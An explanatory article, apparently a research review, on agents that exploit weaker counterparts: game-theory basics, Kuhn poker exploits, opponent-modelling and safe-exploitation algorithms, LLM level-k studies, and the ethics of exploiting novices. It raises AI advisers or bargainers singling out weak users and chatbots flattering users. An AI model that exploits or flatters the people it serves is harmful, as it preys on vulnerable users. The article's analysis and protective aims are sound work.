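# Agents that exploit weaker counterparts selectively, and what could protect people

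## What does it mean to exploit a weaker counterpart?

Selective exploitation is behaviour that changes with how skilled the other party seems to be, so that weaker parties lose more. Strong card players do it routinely, and a poker program or an AI system that advises or bargains may do it too. The question now extends to AI because developers train agents on interactions with people of very unequal skill, and an agent with enough of this experience may learn which people to exploit. A poker program might learn which opponents fold too easily, and a chatbot might learn which users reward it for telling them what they want to hear.

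Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's result depends on what the others do.

### Games, equilibrium and best responses

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy assigns an action, or a probability to each possible action, in every situation the player could meet. AI researchers usually call this a "policy". A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins the other loses, as in two-player poker. Other games are general-sum. For example, if a seller would take as little as $100 for a phone and a buyer would pay up to $200, both gain at any price in between, but each extra dollar on the price still moves from the buyer to the seller.

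A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against one particular strategy of the other player.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much equilibrium play can differ from exploiting an opponent. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each sign a third of the time, and the game's value is 0. Suppose the opponent plays Rock 50% of the time, Paper 25% and Scissors 25%. A player who always shows Paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Always showing Rock averages 0, and always showing Scissors averages −0.25. The equilibrium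 player, who mixes all three equally, averages 0, so the opponent loses nothing on average by favoring Rock against this player.

Always showing Paper has a price, however. If the opponent notices and switches to Scissors, the Paper player loses 1 in every round. Game theorists measure this exposure as exploitability: how much a perfectly informed opponent could win from a strategy beyond the value of the game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, write it for a strategy σ as

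exploitability(σ) = (the most any opponent strategy wins against σ) − (the value of the game to that opponent).

An equilibrium strategy scores 0 on this measure, the Rock-heavy opponent scores 0.25, and the player who always shows Paper scores 1. So the best response to this mildly flawed strategy is four times as exploitable as the strategy itself. The ratio is the same for a player who compromises by showing Paper in a tenth of rounds and mixing all three moves equally in the rest, which earns 0.025 a round and risks 0.1. Researchers who study safe exploitation look for ways to make such gains while limiting the exploiter's own possible loss.

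### Kuhn poker

Rock-paper-scissors lacks the hidden information that makes poker interesting. The mathematician Harold Kuhn published the smallest useful poker game in 1950. The deck contains only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players puts in one chip (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays unseen. The first player may check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the chip. After a check, the second player may also check or may bet one chip, and if they bet, the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The loser of a hand therefore loses one or two chips.

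In equilibrium, the second player always bets or calls with the King. With the Queen, this player never bets and calls a bet one time in three. With the Jack, the player never calls, but bluffs one time in three after a check. The first player has many equilibrium strategies. The simplest never opens with a bet, always folds the Jack to a bet, always calls with the King, and calls with the Queen one time in three. Across the six possible deals, the first player then loses an average of 1 chip with the Jack and 1/3 with the Queen, and wins 7/6 with the King. The average of the three is −1/18, which is the value of the game to the first player. This loss comes from having to act first, so players who swap seats each hand break even on average.

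*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) studies a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, and uses Kuhn poker with a set of deliberately bad opponents. One of them, the "nit", bets and calls only with the King. Another, the "maniac", bluffs with every Jack and calls every bet with the Queen. Averaged over both seats, equilibrium play earns exactly 0 against either of them, while a best response earns 0.25 chips a hand from each. The best response to the nit is to bluff with every Jack and never call with the Queen. Against the maniac it is nearly the opposite, to never bluff and always call with the Queen.

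What happens when a player brings the wrong plan to the table follows from the same six deals. These are average chips a hand over both seats, with the King always betting when it can:

| Player's policy | Against the nit | Against the maniac | Against an equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response to the nit | +1/4 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Best response to the maniac | −1/6 | +1/4 | 0 |
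| Identify the opponent, then respond | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |

The bottom row leaves out the hands needed to identify an opponent, and a player can lose a lot during those hands in real play. The table still shows an incentive to identify each opponent and adapt, because no single fixed policy in it wins from both weak players.

### Three ways to win more from weak players

If a program takes more from novices than from experts, that alone is not enough evidence to conclude that it preys on novices.

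The program may just be better and play everyone the same way. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player in the second seat wins 1/18 of a chip per hand from another equilibrium player. The same player, without changing any of its probabilities, wins 2/9 of a chip per hand from an opponent who never bets and folds to every bet. That is four times as much, and the difference comes entirely from the opponent's errors.

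The program may instead follow a fixed policy aimed at common errors. A designer who believes that most people overplay Rock could build a machine that always plays Paper. The machine targets a weakness and profits if the designer is right about the population, but it treats a careful player the same as everyone else. Such a policy can also lose heavily to people who err in the opposite direction, as the table shows.

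Selective exploitation requires a policy that changes with the counterpart's inferred skill, for example by playing cautiously against an expert and more greedily once the evidence points to a novice. This is narrower than opponent modelling, which means estimating how a particular counterpart behaves from their observed play. Distinguishing an overly cautious poker player from an equally weak but overly aggressive one is opponent modelling. Opponent modelling becomes selective exploitation when the agent uses its estimates to decide which counterparts are weak enough to play greedily against.

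These differences matter because the remedies differ. Hiding the counterpart's identity and history would deprive a selective exploiter of the information it uses to single out weaker counterparts, but would have no effect on a program that is merely better.

A test for selective exploitation keeps the agent and the situation the same and changes only the counterpart, or only what the agent knows about the counterpart. In poker, that means the same trained program holding the same card in the same seat after the same betting. The test compares the agent's behaviour rather than its winnings, because even a fixed policy earns different amounts from different people. A change in behaviour is not enough to show exploitation, since a good teacher also speaks differently to a beginner. The change must also leave the weaker party worse off than the agent's usual conduct would have.

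Murgoci and colleagues ran a test close to this one. Their agent reads a record of the earlier hands against its current opponent, and they evaluated the same trained network with that record and with it hidden. Against the seven bad Kuhn opponents from its training, the agent won about 0.38 chips a hand with the record and 0.09 without. Against seven opponents kept out of training, it won 0.10 and 0.03. Since nothing else differed, most of the agent's profit must come from changing its play in response to what it has seen. However, Murgoci and colleagues wrote the opponents as tables of fixed probabilities, and all but one play the same way throughout (the exception alternates between two such tables), so these results don't show how well the method would read a person.

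### Sophistication as depth of reasoning

The comparison needs counterparts who differ in sophistication, that is, in how well they reason about the interaction and about the agent they face. Behavioural economists have a simple way to put a number on one part of this. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not think about the others at all and acts by some default. A level-1 player expects level-0 opponents and gives the best response to them. A level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. In the notation of Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, the action at level k is

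a(k) = BR(a(k−1)),

where BR stands for best response. A related family of models, cognitive hierarchy, lets each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels.

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random and average 50, so level-1 players guess 33, level-2 players guess 22 and level-3 players guess 15. The guesses approach 0, the Nash equilibrium, as the level rises. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes equilibrium as the limit of infinitely deep reasoning, which is right for this game but not for every game. In rock-paper-scissors, if level-0 players choose Rock, then level-1 players choose Paper, level-2 players choose Scissors and level-3 players choose Rock again, so the choices repeat in a cycle and never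 approach a limit.

Because the choices form a circle, an observer who sees Rock cannot tell a level-0 player from a level-3 player. Zhang and Sarkar find the same problem in a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning, where a level-2 bargainer asks for the same thing as a level-0 bargainer. Deeper reasoning is also not enough to win, because the level-2 player's Scissors loses to the level-0 player's Rock. To profit from a shallow reasoner, a player has to be exactly one step ahead, which requires correctly estimating how shallow the other person's reasoning is.

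Language models adjust to such estimates, at least when someone supplies them. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 50 times under each of three descriptions of the other players: humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you". The prompts were otherwise identical. In 21 of the 28 models, the guesses changed with the description, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Among the other seven, GPT-3.5 Turbo always guessed 50 and GPT-4.1 nano always guessed 0. A guess of 0 is the equilibrium play, but it would lose to most groups of people.

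Kim takes the shift as a sign of self-awareness. A more modest reading, which is enough here, is that most of these models expected people to reason less deeply than machines and answered accordingly. The same agent therefore behaved differently in the same situation when its counterpart was supposedly weaker. This falls short of selective exploitation, because the models were responding to a label and no actual person stood to lose.

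Judging an opponent from its behaviour is harder than working from a description. Zhang and Sarkar tested four newer models on four games designed so that each depth of reasoning within the range leads to a different action. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, the models usually played at the right depth, up to ten steps. When they had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves, accuracy dropped sharply, by amounts that varied widely between games. The mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps; the models seldom miscalculated a best response. So in these tests the models were weak at judging the counterpart, which selective exploitation requires.

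Level-k is only a partial measure. A user who reasons well about other people may know nothing about the price of used phones, be tired, or trust a polite machine too readily.

### When exploiting becomes unfair

Game theorists use "exploit" to describe payoffs, without blaming anyone, as when they say that Paper exploits a player who favours Rock. In ordinary moral speech, the word is an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and excludes the chess player who attacks a weakness in an opponent's defence, since nobody condemns that. Some philosophers link exploitation less closely to wrongness. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, holds that exploiting people means making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that we typically think this shameful, though it is not wrong by definition. On either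 view, exploitation in the game theorist's sense is not enough by itself to justify a moral complaint.

Answering a reader's question in *Is it morally wrong to profit from other people's mistakes or stupidity?*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2005) says that players in competitive games such as chess and poker may trick opponents into mistakes and profit from them, on three conditions. The rules must permit the move. The rules themselves must be morally acceptable. And the opponent must have entered voluntarily, not because the player lured them in by exploiting their stupidity, for instance by pretending to be bad at the game. If any of these conditions fails, exploitation in the technical sense becomes exploitation in the moral sense.

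Pogge's permission clearly covers a poker program at a table of willing adults. It does not cover exploiting a person who asks an AI system for advice, because that person has not entered a contest and has no reason to guard against the adviser. Bargaining falls in between. Pogge extends the permission to competition among firms, and a professional buyer expects the other side to push. It is much less clear whether a shopper who types a question into a seller's chat window has agreed to anything similar. Robert Goodin's definition of exploitation, which the encyclopedia quotes, fits such cases well: "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so".

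Alan Wertheimer proposed a more concrete test for trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a fair price is the one a hypothetical competitive market would produce, because at that price neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's decision-making capacity or particular vulnerabilities. Including decision-making capacity brings the test very close to selective exploitation. The encyclopedia objects that unequal information is not always unfair, since teachers and other experts properly earn a living from knowing more than their customers. That seems right, so a gap in skill is not enough to make a trade unfair. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Exploitation* entry lists a narrower proposal by the legal scholar John Hill, for whom an exploitative offer creates or uses a psychological vulnerability that disturbs a person's ability to reason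 effectively. On that account, a seller who knows more than a customer is not exploiting them unless the seller creates or uses such a vulnerability.

Wertheimer's approach also raises a measurement problem. In the earlier example, a buyer values a phone at $200. Suppose a competitive market would price it at $150, but a skilled seller talks the buyer, a novice, into paying $195. The novice is $5 better off than with no phone and $45 worse off than at the fair price, so whether the novice lost depends on the baseline. The value of the game is a natural baseline in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game somebody has to choose one and defend it.

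Blame is also harder to assign when the exploiter is a machine. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiters must gain unfairly and also believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other party. A trained program probably doesn't believe this, but the company that runs it can read its records and may well be in a position where it ought to believe it.

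Selectivity and unfairness often occur together, but either can occur without the other. John Locke thought that a merchant may charge a whole famine-stricken town the high price that scarcity produces there, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that ordinarily sells for £100, because that price is fitted to one buyer's weakness. A shopkeeper who doubles the price of snow shovels for everyone during a blizzard, from $15 to $30, may also be exploiting people, without singling anyone out. A poker player who eases off against experts and presses beginners is being selective, but does nothing wrong if everyone is playing willingly.

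## How does a poker program find and use an opponent's mistakes?

A poker program that plays many hands against the same opponent can find mistakes by recording how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each situation, and comparing these frequencies with those of an equilibrium player. It uses the differences to build a model of the opponent's whole strategy, then computes and plays a response that does well against the model. The program updates the counts, the model and the response as it plays more hands.

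Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, built such a loop for two-player limit Texas Hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear between betting rounds, and every raise has a fixed size. The game has about 10^18 states, so even in a long match the program observes only a tiny part of an opponent's strategy.

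### Deviation-based best response

Ganzfried and Sandholm call their algorithm deviation-based best response. Before the match, it computes an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game that treats similar hands as the same. During the match, it keeps a separate count for every sequence of public actions. For each action the opponent could take at that point, it estimates

frequency = (p × N + c) / (N + n),

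where p is the equilibrium frequency of the action, n is how many times the program has seen the opponent in this situation, and c is how many of those times the opponent took the action. N is a number of imaginary hands of equilibrium play, which Ganzfried and Sandholm set to 5. Suppose an equilibrium player raises half the time and the opponent has raised once in five chances. The estimate is (2.5 + 1)/10 = 35%, halfway between the equilibrium's 50% and the observed 20%. After 30 raises in 100 chances, it is 31%, and the imaginary hands hardly matter.

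An opponent who raises 30% of the time could be doing it with any 30% of hands, so the algorithm cautiously assumes these are the best 30%. To model this, it starts from the equilibrium strategy and removes the weakest raising hands until the raising frequency matches the estimate. It then computes a best response to the model, which takes only seconds in a sufficiently simplified game.

The program starts its model of the opponent from equilibrium play, which it assumes where it has no data, and it assumes an error only where it has seen some evidence of one. A model built from observations alone would be undefined in every situation the opponent has not yet met, and one or two observations would change it drastically. A model that started from random play would be full of mistakes that the opponent doesn't make. Starting from equilibrium also means that the program needs no database of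 human games and no expert's list of typical weaknesses.

In the experiments, the program played its equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands while it collected data. After that, it recomputed the model and the response every 50 hands. Each match had 3,000 hands. To reduce the effect of lucky cards, the players then repeated those hands with the seats swapped and the memory wiped. Four of the opponents were crude programs named for how they play. The other three had entered the annual computer poker competition in 2008 or 2009, and Ganzfried and Sandholm picked them because they had done worst. The table gives winnings in small bets per hand. A small bet is the size of a raise in the early rounds.

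| Opponent | Equilibrium program | Deviation-based best response |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.854 | 1.769 |
| AlwaysFold | 0.646 | 0.719 |
| AlwaysCall | 0.582 | 0.930 |
| AlwaysRaise | 0.791 | 1.391 |
| GUS2 | 0.636 | 0.807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.665 | 1.156 |
| Tommybot | 0.552 | 1.054 |

Modelling raised the winnings against all seven opponents and nearly doubled them against Tommybot. The gain from exploiting is larger than the table shows, because both programs play identically for the first third of each match. If the modelling program averaged the equilibrium program's 0.552 against Tommybot in those hands, it averaged about 1.3 in the rest. The gain against AlwaysFold is small because AlwaysFold can lose only the forced opening bets, and the equilibrium program already wins most of those.

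Ganzfried and Sandholm did not test the algorithm on strong opponents, and warned that a strong one might exploit it heavily. They suggested checking the program's win rate from time to time and exploiting only while it stays above a threshold. A program with this rule would exploit opponents selectively, so a designer who only wants to avoid losing to experts can end up with an agent that singles out novices.

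Programs have modelled opponents since the 1990s. Murgoci and colleagues recount that early programs fed hand-made statistics to expert systems and small neural networks, and that later ones used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, but still fed them summaries of past play instead of the raw record. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) dropped the explicit model, which takes a lot of data to train, and taught a network to adjust to a new opponent after a few interactions.

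*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) first trains a network to imitate equilibrium play in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The network then receives running frequencies of the opponent's folds, calls and raises, and training moves it toward the best response, further for more exploitable opponents. Against twelve flawed opponents not included in its training, it earned on average 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play (the big blind is the larger forced opening bet). Most of that gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average falls to about 0.04. The network had trouble exploiting small mistakes, and against the three opponents closest to equilibrium it did worse than if it had never tried.

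### The folded Queen

Kuhn poker is small enough to show every step of an exploit. Suppose the second player always folds a Queen to a bet, instead of calling one time in three as in equilibrium, but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. The first player has been using the simplest equilibrium strategy, which never opens with a bet. To exploit the mistake, the first player only needs to start betting every Jack as a bluff.

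The six deals are equally likely. The table shows the first player's average result in each.

| First player's card, second player's card | Never bet first | Bluff every Jack, Queen folds | Bluff every Jack, Queen calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Queen | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Jack, King | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Queen, Jack | +2/3 | +2/3 | +2/3 |
| Queen, King | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| King, Jack | +4/3 | +4/3 | +4/3 |
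| King, Queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | −1/3 | +2/3 | −7/3 |
| Average per hand | −1/18 | +1/9 | −7/18 |

The bluff changes only the top two rows. In the others, the first player checks as before:

- **Queen against Jack:** the second player checks two times in three, and the first player wins 1. Otherwise the second player bluffs, and the first player wins 2 by calling a third of the time and loses 1 by folding the rest, which averages zero. The total is 2/3.
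- **Queen against King:** the King always bets, so the first player loses 1 two times in three and 2 one time in three, or 4/3 on average.
- **King against Jack:** the first player wins 2 when the Jack bluffs and 1 when it checks, for an average of 4/3.
- **King against Queen:** both check, and the first player wins 1.

The equilibrium strategy in the first column earns the same whether or not the opponent folds Queens, because the first player never makes the bet that would reveal the mistake. Bluffing turns a loss of 1/18 of a chip a hand into a profit of 1/9, a gain of 1/6, and no other strategy earns more against this opponent. If the opponent notices and calls every time, however, the first player loses 7/18 a hand, which is 1/3 more than the equilibrium strategy loses.

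If the opponent calls with a fraction c of Queens, the first player averages 1/9 − c/2 by bluffing, which beats checking only when c is below 1/3. An equilibrium opponent calls with exactly 1/3 of Queens, so bluffing and checking earn the same. The program's profit depends on estimating c correctly and on c not changing.

### Hidden cards and short matches

A program that kept to the equilibrium strategy in this example would never discover that its opponent folds Queens. Kuhn poker has other equilibrium strategies for the first player, and Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) found in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that a program learns more by using those that bet often. In the one that bets most often, the first player bets every King and one Jack in three. An equilibrium opponent would then call with a Queen in an average of 2 hands out of 27. If 50 hands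 go by without such a call, the program has good reason to suspect that its opponent folds too much, since an equilibrium opponent would go that long without calling with a Queen only about 2% of the time.

A person may play only 50 or 100 hands against the same opponent. Hoehn and colleagues measured how much a program can learn in that time against opponents whose strategies never change. Even in a three-card game, it took about 200 hands to get close to the maximum profit against one typical opponent, and most others took longer. But a program that explored for 50 hands and then switched to exploiting did nearly as well as possible over matches of up to 400 hands.

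Much more is hidden in larger games. A player who folds doesn't show their cards, so the program often learns what the opponent did but not which cards they held. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that many earlier programs also draw conclusions in a flawed way. They sample a handful of possible strategies in advance and shift weight among them as evidence arrives. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays Rock 80% of the time, but the sampled strategies play it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No mixture of these plays Rock more than 50% of the time, so the model stays wrong however long the match lasts.

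Ganzfried's own method searches over all possible strategies instead. Playing first in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, it reached 0.573 chips a hand after 3,000 hands. The sampling methods ended between 0.537 and 0.557, a perfect response would have earned 0.576, and the most profitable equilibrium strategy against each opponent earned 0.173. Even the crude models earned most of the available profit, so a program can do well against a weak player without modeling that player accurately. However, these random opponents make much larger mistakes than a competent human would.

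Errors in a program's model of its opponent do more harm against better players. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested an adaptive agent whose model averages over the opponent's hidden card, and reports that the agent adapted early to an exploitable opponent in matches of 2,000 hands. Against a near-equilibrium opponent in Leduc Hold'em, the agent's average reward was 0.16 lower in the second thousand hands than in the first, because its response to the flawed model was itself exploitable.

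Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a single hand that went wrong in a similar way. Six hands after the program started exploiting AlwaysRaise, it held a very weak hand at the end of a long series of raises. It had almost no data on how this opponent responds to a raise so late in a hand, because the equilibrium strategy it had played earlier rarely made one. Its model therefore predicted that AlwaysRaise would fold weak hands, as the equilibrium strategy does. The program raised as a bluff, and AlwaysRaise raised again. The program's win rate in this match fell for several hundred hands before recovering.

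Google and Kaggle's poker tests for language models remove some of these obstacles. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play each other in blocks of 100 hands. Each model received the full text of the earlier hands in the block, including both players' cards, even when a hand was folded. They prompted the models to play the equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands overall, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third in total winnings, because it won by large margins in its good matchups. Nobody can tell whether Grok 4 was adapting to weak players or had a fixed style that happened to suit some opponents without a test that hides the history, like the one Murgoci and colleagues ran.

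### Biased players who give themselves away

Some human habits take far fewer rounds to exploit. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers a player who sees only the opponent's moves, without knowing the rules of the game or ever finding out who won a round. The opponent knows the game but chooses moves by a biased rule. The games resemble rock-paper-scissors but can have any number of moves, each of which beats at least one other move and loses to at least one.

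The simplest biased opponent always plays whatever beats the other player's last move. In rock-paper-scissors, if the uninformed player plays Rock, the opponent plays Paper in the next round, which reveals that Paper beats Rock. After trying all three moves, the player knows what beats each of them. From then on, if the player's last move was Rock, the opponent will play Paper, so the player plays Scissors. In a game with n moves, the player wins every round after the first n + 1, which in rock-paper-scissors means from the fifth round onward.

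Other biases take slightly longer to exploit. One opponent commits the gambler's fallacy and plays to beat the move the player has used least, as if that move were overdue. In a game with n moves, Blum and Dutz's method beats this opponent in every round from round 3n on, which is round 9 in rock-paper-scissors. Another opponent repeats a winning move and switches to the next move in a fixed order after a loss or a tie. Against this opponent, the player fails to win at most 2n² − 2n + 1 rounds, or 13 in rock-paper-scissors. Blum and Dutz cite an experiment in which people playing rock-paper-scissors behaved similarly, tending to repeat a move that had won and to shift after a loss.

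The method works because the opponent's informed choices reveal the rules. An opponent who always makes the same move reveals nothing about what beats it, so an uninformed player cannot be sure of winning even one round against such an opponent. The proofs assume that the player knows the opponent's bias and that the opponent always follows it. Real people follow their habits only some of the time, so nobody should expect to beat them in nearly every round. But the result shows that an agent can profit from a person's biases even when it knows almost nothing else.

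### Opponents who change or pretend to be weak

A program that learns from the past is also predictable. Suppose that in each round of rock-paper-scissors, it chooses the move that would have scored most against all the opponent's earlier moves, and breaks ties by playing Rock. It opens with Rock, and the opponent plays Paper. The program then plays Scissors to beat Paper, and the opponent plays Rock. Paper would have scored most against one Paper and one Rock, so the program plays Paper, and the opponent plays Scissors. The opponent has now played each move once, so the program's options are tied and it plays Rock again. The cycle then repeats. The opponent wins every round, although the counts of its moves give no sign that it is weak or strong.

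Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare this kind of play to that of a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. They define the deception bonus as how much more the best misleading sequence of moves earns than the best fixed strategy a player could announce in advance. In the example, the bonus is one point a round. In randomly generated games against the same kind of learner, the average bonus was much larger when the games were zero-sum, and it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They also prove that finding even a roughly optimal deception is computationally intractable in general, but this offers little protection in practice because a simple deception may earn enough.

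Poker researchers use the name "get-taught-and-exploited" for the danger that an opponent will teach the program a false pattern and then exploit its response. For example, as long as the program plays first and follows any equilibrium strategy, the second player loses no more on average by folding a Queen than by calling with it. The second player can therefore fold every Queen at no extra loss while the program only collects data, then start calling once the program begins to bluff every Jack.

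Suppose the program has counted 200 folded Queens by then and keeps adding to the same count. Bluffing looks profitable until calls make up a third of the record, which takes 100 calls. A Jack meets a Queen in one deal out of six, so this takes about 600 hands in the first seat. The program loses a third of a chip more per hand than it would with equilibrium play, or about 200 chips in all. It could recover sooner by discarding old hands or monitoring its win rate, but a program that discards hands quickly also has less data on honest opponents. An opponent who learns from being bluffed would cause the same losses without intending to deceive.

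A best response to the model doesn't protect the program against any of this. Studying the counts more closely can't solve the problem, because a skilled player and a novice who each fold 200 Queens leave the same record. One remedy is a compromise such as a restricted Nash response, which gives up some profit to limit how much the program can lose.

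## How can an agent exploit mistakes safely, and whom does the safety protect?

Safe exploitation means profiting from an opponent's mistakes while limiting the loss if the agent's model of the opponent is wrong or the opponent was only pretending to be weak. In the strictest version, the agent must earn at least the value of the game on average over a whole match, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium play automatically meets this standard. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no program could both meet it and exploit its opponent, but they disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

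### Gifts

One solution depends on gifts, which are mistakes that raise the other player's expected winnings even when that player follows an equilibrium strategy. An agent can risk what it has received in gifts and still average at least the value of the game.

Plain rock-paper-scissors contains no gifts, because an even mix of the three signs averages 0 against every opponent. Letting the agent stake its actual winnings instead is not safe. Suppose the agent mixes evenly in the first round, then shows Paper in the second if it won and mixes evenly again if it didn't. An opponent who knows this plan shows Scissors after losing. The agent then loses 1 in the second round of one match in three, on average, so its average total over the two rounds is −1/3. Any other plan that departs from the even mix also fails, because the opponent can mix evenly until the agent deviates, punish the deviation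 once, and mix evenly for the rest of the match.

Now suppose the opponent has a fourth option, which is to forfeit the round and give the agent one point. After receiving such a gift, the agent can play Paper for a round, which risks at most one point, and still average at least 0 over the match.

In poker, the agent has to work out how much a mistake was worth. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe a running tally k, which starts at 0 and changes after every hand:

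k(new) = k(old) + u(σ, τ) − v.

Here v is the value of the game, σ is the strategy the agent has just used, and u(σ, τ) is what the agent earns on average by playing σ against τ. The strategy τ is the most damaging one the opponent could have been using, given the card they held and what they did with it. This version assumes that both players see all the cards after the hand.

Suppose that in Kuhn poker a novice in the first seat checks a Jack, the agent bets a King, and the novice calls. The novice loses one extra chip by calling, because a Jack can't win. The agent adds only 1/6 to its tally, because this deal comes up in one hand out of six and the novice may play perfectly in the other five. When the agent next plays first, it may risk 1/6 of a chip. Bluffing with every Jack would risk 1/3 of a chip, so it may bluff with a Jack half the time. If the novice then folds a Queen to the bluff,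 the tally rises to 1/4. Otherwise the tally returns to 0, unless the novice makes another such mistake.

Because τ is always the worst case for the agent that fits the evidence, the tally grows on average by no more than what the agent actually wins above the value of the game. The agent never risks more than the tally, so the tally never falls below 0. So the agent's average winnings over the match are at least the value of the game.

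Many costly mistakes are not gifts. For example, a second player who folds every Queen to a bet loses nothing extra to any equilibrium strategy, so a strictly safe agent can't start bluffing to exploit this mistake. The overcautious nit and the reckless maniac also lose nothing extra to equilibrium strategies, so the agent earns nothing from either. Gifts in Kuhn poker come from cruder errors, such as calling with a Jack or folding a King.

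In Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments with Kuhn poker, aggressive safe exploitation earned much more than choosing the most profitable equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent who starts weak and then turns strong, all their safe methods also did better than an ordinary best response. Jeary and Turrini tested adapted versions of three of these methods in Kuhn poker with four bet sizes. In the first, the agent always risks up to the current tally. In the second, it plays the equilibrium until the tally covers the full risk of a best response. In the third, it saves its gifts for the end of the match. The agent played first for 1,000 hands against each of four opponents, and Jeary and Turrini repeated each match 40,000 times. The table gives the agent's average winnings per hand, in units of the ante.

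| Opponent | Equilibrium play | Save gifts for the end | Wait for a full best response | Risk up to the tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.239 | 0.321 | 0.445 | 0.583 |
| Stays close to equilibrium | −0.027 | −0.027 | −0.018 | −0.010 |
| Random for 100 hands, then a perfect best response | −0.018 | −0.029 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| Equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.055 | −0.056 |

An agent that risked up to the tally won an extra 0.344 a hand from the random player, about 20 times the extra 0.017 it won from the player close to equilibrium. It won nothing extra from the equilibrium player.

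### Restricted Nash response

A strictly safe agent gives up a lot of profit, and many designers would risk a small loss to earn more of it. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes facing a new version of a program whose old version is well known. The new version might play 75% of hands as the old one did and the rest in some unknown way.

A restricted Nash response is the agent's half of an equilibrium in a modified game. With probability p, the opponent must follow the agent's model of it for the whole hand. Otherwise the opponent plays freely, and the agent can't tell which is happening. At p = 0, the response is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

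Bluffing against the opponent who folds every Queen is profitable as long as they call less than a third of the time. At p = 0.75, the opponent is free to play differently only a quarter of the time, which limits the overall calling rate to 25%, so the restricted response bluffs with every Jack. At p = 0.5, the opponent is free half the time and can call often enough to make bluffing unprofitable, so the agent stays at equilibrium. The agent switches between these strategies at p = 2/3. Kuhn poker has so few decisions that the agent changes its play all at once, but in larger games different decisions switch at different values of p, so the agent moves toward the best response in small steps as p rises.

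Johanson and colleagues prove that no equally safe strategy earns more against the model. Suppose the restricted response σ has exploitability ε. The free opponent does as much damage as possible, so σ earns

p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε)

in the modified game. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against the same free opponent. If it also earned more than σ against the model, it would earn more in total. But σ is a best response in the modified game, so that is impossible.

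They tested restricted responses in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They chose p so that each response could lose only about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand to a perfect opponent in a simplified version of the game. A player who always folds loses 750. They also computed approximate best responses, typically from five million observed hands. The table gives each response's winnings, in the same units, against three of the eight programs in the test and on average against all eight.

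| Opponent modelled | Equilibrium program wins | Restricted response wins | Best response wins | Restricted response, average against all eight | Best response, average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 46 | −148 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |

The best response to A60 won a very large amount from A60 and lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60 but still made a profit on average, which makes it much more practical when the opponent's identity is uncertain.

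### Checking the risk before playing

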